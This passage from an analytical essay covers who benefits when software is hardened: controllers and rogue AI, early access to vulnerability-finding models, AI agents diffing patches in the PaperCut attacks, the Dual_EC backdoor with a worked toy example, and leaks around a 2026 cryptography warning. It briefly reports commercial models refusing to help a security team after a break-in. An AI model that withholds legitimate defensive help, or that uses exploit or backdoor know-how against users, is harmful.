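Another version is that lawful controllers have more to lose. This is clearly right for most of them. A clinic, a shop or a person with a phone never breaks into anything, so G is zero, apart from any indirect benefit from police hacking, and all of dL is a gain. It is less clear for governments. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that a smaller, less advanced country can threaten the many digital targets of an advanced one, which implies a high L for rich countries. But the United States has used zero-days heavily for decades, so its G is high too. A surveillance state also has a lot to lose, since its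 files and cameras all depend on computers.

People with more to lose don't always protect it. Murphy and Stone point out that a company is rarely liable for the harm its customers suffer when somebody steals their data, so spending too little on security may make sense for the company. A secret police force whose files name its officers suffers more of the harm itself.

States can still use physical force when hacking stops working. Murphy and Stone think the threat of arrest already deters some intruders. It may deter fewer in future if, as Lohn expects, AI removes clues such as an attacker's language and working hours. Force is a good answer to the worry about gangs whose servers are within reach of the police, and a partial one for rogue AI. It makes things worse for dissidents, because the contest shifts to physical force, which favours states over everyone else whether or not they deserve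 it.

Several technical advantages that Lohn lists for defenders also go to whoever controls the system, even if they took it over recently. Defenders design the network, can slow down suspicious connections, and can run powerful AI on large servers, while an intruder has to stay small to avoid notice.

### Why the order of events matters

If hardening helps whoever holds a system, much depends on who holds it at the time. The earlier calculation about rogue AI followed a single seizure, but over many years systems change hands in both directions. Let a be the chance that a system in good hands falls into bad ones in a given year, and b the chance that a system in bad hands returns to good ones. Over time, the share in bad hands settles at

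a / (a + b)

If a is 2% and b is 6%, the share settles at a quarter. If hardening cuts both chances by 90%, to 0.2% and 0.6%, it still does. Hardening that works equally against everyone doesn't change the level the share settles at, but the share takes much longer to reach it, so the starting point matters for longer.

| Share in bad hands at the start | After ten years without hardening | After ten years with hardening |
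|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 7% |
| 60% | 40% | 57% |

With these invented numbers, hardening is a good idea if most important systems are in good hands and a bad idea otherwise. It would also be good to retake the systems in bad hands and then harden everything.

The two chances needn't fall equally. Physical force can keep b high, because police can still raid a gang's server room. But a can stay high too, because people can gain control of systems without hacking them. An officer who seizes a ministry in a coup also gets its passwords, and the hardening that a decent government paid for then protects the new regime. Jervis similarly argues that states, however peaceful now, can't bind their successors. Hardening early is therefore safest where nobody can easily take control by promotion, election fraud or force, which is truer of a family's phones than of a security ministry.

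The same rule about order applies to a single network, because a fix may leave earlier intruders inside, as with NetScaler. An administrator who patches before searching may leave an intruder in place while shutting out others who might have exposed it. It is better to find the intruder first, then replace the stolen passwords, rebuild the machines and patch them before reconnecting them.

An administrator can choose that order for one network, but the publisher of a free, verified library can't choose it for everyone who downloads the library. A ministry that reformers have just taken over and one that still runs a secret prison can download it on the same day.

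## Can hardening be given to some and withheld from others?

Anyone can download a free library, including any of the 123 that Claude verified. But people have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and a company with the best tool for finding flaws can decide who uses that tool first. Governments have also tried to reserve a way into systems for themselves, and to warn their allies of a danger before warning anyone else.

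### Mythos and the defenders' head start

Differential access means giving defenders strong security AI before attackers can get anything as good. In 2025, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, described options ranging from encouraging everyone to use weaker tools to reserving the most dangerous ones for a few vetted defenders.

Anthropic tried the stricter kind in April 2026. It judged its Claude Mythos Preview model too good at finding vulnerabilities for a public release, and offered it only to selected companies so that they could scan and fix their own software. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier reports that Mozilla used it to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, all since fixed. He suspects that Anthropic was also presenting a practical necessity as caution, because Mythos was very expensive to run and the company seemed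 to lack the computing power for a general release.

The lead over the public lasted about six weeks at most. By mid-May, Britain's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, was comparable. The company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models, though it is easier to find a flaw once somebody has shown that it exists. Also in May, Google announced in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop.

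OpenAI later did something similar. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. It said it would release the model widely but at first give only trusted testers access to its strongest hacking abilities.

The company also has to decide who counts as a defender. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's security team after the July break-in, while the NSA is reportedly using Mythos to hack other people's systems. A dissident group like the Cyber Partisans would presumably get no access. So early access tends to favour large companies and friendly governments. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect widely used software, since they write most of it.

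### What a fix tells attackers

Mozilla's 271 fixes went to everyone who updates Firefox, which can include both a police officer in Minsk and the people she is watching.

A maker could try to withhold hardening from some users, but past attempts have worked badly. In the 1990s, American export rules required browsers sold abroad to use deliberately weak encryption, including 512-bit RSA keys. Programmers left support for the weak keys in their software long after the rules had changed. In 2015, researchers discovered that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites, including the NSA's site, into using these keys, then break a key with about $100 of rented computing.

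Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. This used to be slow, skilled work. Google explained in its November 2026 report that AI is better suited to it than to hunting for zero-days, because the model has to read only two versions of the code and the maker's notes, not a whole program. Attackers sometimes don't have to wait for the official release, according to Hindustan Times. Somebody published an early copy of PHP's repaired code before the October fix came out, so attackers could study the repair before users could install it.

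Google found a criminal system doing this without human help, but Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* notes that Google didn't show that all the system's attacks worked.

The attacks on PaperCut, a program that offices and schools use to manage printing, are better documented. PaperCut published a security notice on 27 August 2026. On 31 August an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, downloaded the old and repaired versions and had AI agents compare them. The agents broke into their first real victim just under four hours later. When the full campaign began the next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By 2 September they had compromised at least 440 installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries, according to GreyNoise, a security company that observed the attacks. Nearly half of the installations were in education.

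The attacker used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so American companies' restrictions on their own models didn't prevent the campaign. Hardening still helped. The agents gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, and a firewall blocked them at least once.

Even the attacker had trouble sparing the countries it meant to spare. The agents had a list of 28 countries to avoid, but 20 of the 440 installations were in those countries, including nine in South Africa and one in China.

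Let i be the time an organisation takes to install a fix and e the time attackers take to turn the fix into an exploit. If i is longer than e, the organisation is exposed for

i − e

Suppose a school installs updates 14 days after their release. If attackers need ten days to exploit the flaw an update fixes, the school is exposed for four days. If AI cuts their time to one day, the school is exposed for 13. The same delay helps police break into the servers of gangs that are slow to update. India's cybersecurity agency asks organisations to fix known, actively exploited flaws on internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible. Many older devices can't be fixed this way because their makers no longer release updates.

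### Dual_EC: a back door for "nobody but us"

American intelligence officials call a weakness "nobody but us" if they can use it and their rivals can't. Such a weakness would seem to allow selective hardening. Everybody would use the same product, which would keep out criminals and foreign spies but not the agency that knew the secret.

The best-known case is Dual_EC, a random number generator that NIST adopted as a standard in 2006. Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. Dual_EC relied on two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points follow a special rule for addition. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result on a well-chosen curve. At each step, the generator had a secret number s, its state, from which it calculated

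output = x(sQ)

next state = x(sP)

where x means the point's horizontal coordinate. Now suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. Then

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

so that person can turn an output into the next state, and from there predict everything that follows. The real generator dropped 16 bits of each output, but this only meant trying up to 65,536 possibilities.

The trick also works with powers and remainders, which are easier to calculate by hand. With Q = 5, d = 3 and remainders taken after division by 23, P = 5³ mod 23 = 10. If the state is 4, the output is 5⁴ mod 23 = 4, and the next state is 10⁴ mod 23 = 18. An eavesdropper who sees the output and knows d can calculate 4³ mod 23 = 18, the secret next state. Anyone could find d by trial and error with numbers this small, but no outsider is known to have found it for the numbers in the standard.

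Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out in 2007 that such a d could exist, but did not claim that anyone had it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had worked to influence the standard, and NIST dropped Dual_EC the following year.

By then somebody else had made use of it in firewalls made by Juniper, an American network equipment company. Juniper's NetScreen firewalls used Dual_EC with the company's own Q. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's code and replaced that Q with one for which they presumably knew the matching d. With that d they could have decrypted traffic that customers, including US government agencies, sent through the firewalls' private connections. Juniper disclosed the tampering in December 2015. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the intruders belonged to a group linked to the Chinese government.

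As far as anyone knows, the NSA never lost its secret number, if it had one. The intruders didn't need it because they could install their own by changing one constant, and Juniper didn't notice the change for three years. Even a back door that opens for only one key gives intruders a mechanism they can take over.

### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

Lawful wiretap systems are a public version of the same idea. Since 1994, American law has required phone companies to be able to intercept calls when a court orders it. In October 2024, news organisations reported that Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several phone companies and, at some of them, into the systems that handle these orders. The White House later said the hackers had breached at least nine American companies. The FBI said they had copied large numbers of call records and some of the information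 police had requested under court orders.

Chinese intelligence could use a list of tapped phones to learn which of its spies the FBI had noticed. That December, American officials advised people worried about interception to use end-to-end encrypted messages, which the FBI had long complained it couldn't read.

However, the hackers mostly seem to have got in through stolen passwords and known flaws in network equipment. They probably could have broken in without the wiretap systems, though those systems made the break-ins more valuable. The earlier Greek case is stronger evidence against built-in access, because there the intruders used the wiretap feature itself to listen to calls.

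### The encryption warning of December 2026

People who find a weakness in everybody's systems can still choose whom to tell. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers.

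VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had been talking to the government since the summer. They hadn't broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. It is unclear whether they all did.

Other organisations learned of the discoveries in stages. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency heard from its American partner through classified channels. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, was also briefed. It moved its deadline for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first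 half of 2027. Mozilla was not told what the discoveries were. Its engineers explain in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* that they are assuming a well-funded state can now break at least one widely used system.

An early start matters because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows how much. Let x be how many years a message must stay secret, y the years until its owner switches to the new cryptography, and z the years until an enemy can break the old kind. Some messages will leak while they still matter if

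x + y > z

Suppose x is 5 and z is 7. An organisation that switches in three years fails the test, because 5 + 3 is more than 7, while one that switches in one year passes. Bringing a deadline forward by two years, as Cloudflare did, could turn a fail into a pass. But switching sooner can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded, unless they stop mattering before their encryption can be broken.

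The secret was also partly out within hours of the government's first public warning, on 2 December. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's advice that the problem was probably with 256-bit elliptic curves. Other cryptographers pointed to one of these, P-256, and Google and Mozilla soon announced they were moving away from it. Just over half of the website certificates issued the previous month contained a P-256 key, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. Neither the companies nor the NSA has confirmed the guess.

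Still, this leak gave attackers much less than the PaperCut update did. Attackers can see from a repaired program which lines were wrong, but when a browser stops using P-256, they learn at most that somebody has found a problem with it, and they still have to do the mathematics. Withholding the method therefore makes more sense here than it would for an ordinary software flaw. In July, Anthropic published the weaknesses it had found that affected no system in use, including an attack on a new signature scheme called HAWK.

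Secrecy also has drawbacks. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. People without access to the secret information can't compare the risk of keeping their current algorithms with the risk of switching, and have to trust the companies that the replacements are sound.

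They also have to trust the NSA, whose job includes breaking other countries' encryption. For several months it knew about weaknesses that were unknown to most of the world's security engineers. There is no public evidence that it used them, and it warned publicly sooner than even the companies had expected. But a foreign ministry would have reason to worry about those months.

The remedy is public. Britain's agency says that people whose devices update automatically will get the new protection without doing anything. Secret police whose phones update automatically should get it too.

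### How much a short lead is worth

Schneier doubts that anyone can separate the ability to secure software from the ability to attack it. He writes in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that nobody can teach doctors to treat poisoning without also teaching them how to poison, and that an AI able to find and repair a flaw has the knowledge to exploit it. Companies can restrict their own models, but people will share smaller, unrestricted ones that run on a home computer. He thinks that having the big companies' models report malicious requests might help for "a few months at best". The spread of open models would also shorten the lead that defenders get from early access, though his estimate doesn't cover that.

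He is probably right about the knowledge, and the use of DeepSeek agents in the PaperCut attacks is evidence for his point about the spread. But a short lead is still useful, because repairs made during it can last after it ends. Schneier himself says that attackers will never again be able to use the flaws Mozilla fixed. He also expects the near future to be more dangerous than the long run, when AI should favour defenders. If so, a lead of a few months is worth more now than it will be later. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, made a similar case in August, warning of a "limited window" to strengthen defences.

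Defenders have to find a flaw, write the fix and get people to install it before their lead ends, so one slow step can use up the whole lead. Suppose the lead is six weeks. A browser maker that needs two weeks to find a flaw, one to fix it and one to update its users finishes with two weeks to spare. If a flaw in print servers is found and fixed just as quickly but schools take eight weeks to install the fix, the whole process takes 11 weeks, and attackers can study the repaired version for the last eight. Early access to a better model shortens the first two steps but not the third, so money for automatic updates and for replacing old equipment might help schools more than a longer lead would.

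A lead over attackers also does little to keep hardening from a dangerous controller, who gets the fixes to shared software anyway. If a company refused to let the secret police use its best model on software that only the police run, that software might stay weak for a few more months, until they could download a model good enough to repair it. An outsider would also need a strong model to exploit the weaknesses during that time. The NSA reportedly has one, but a dissident's friends would probably be waiting for the same downloadable model as the police.
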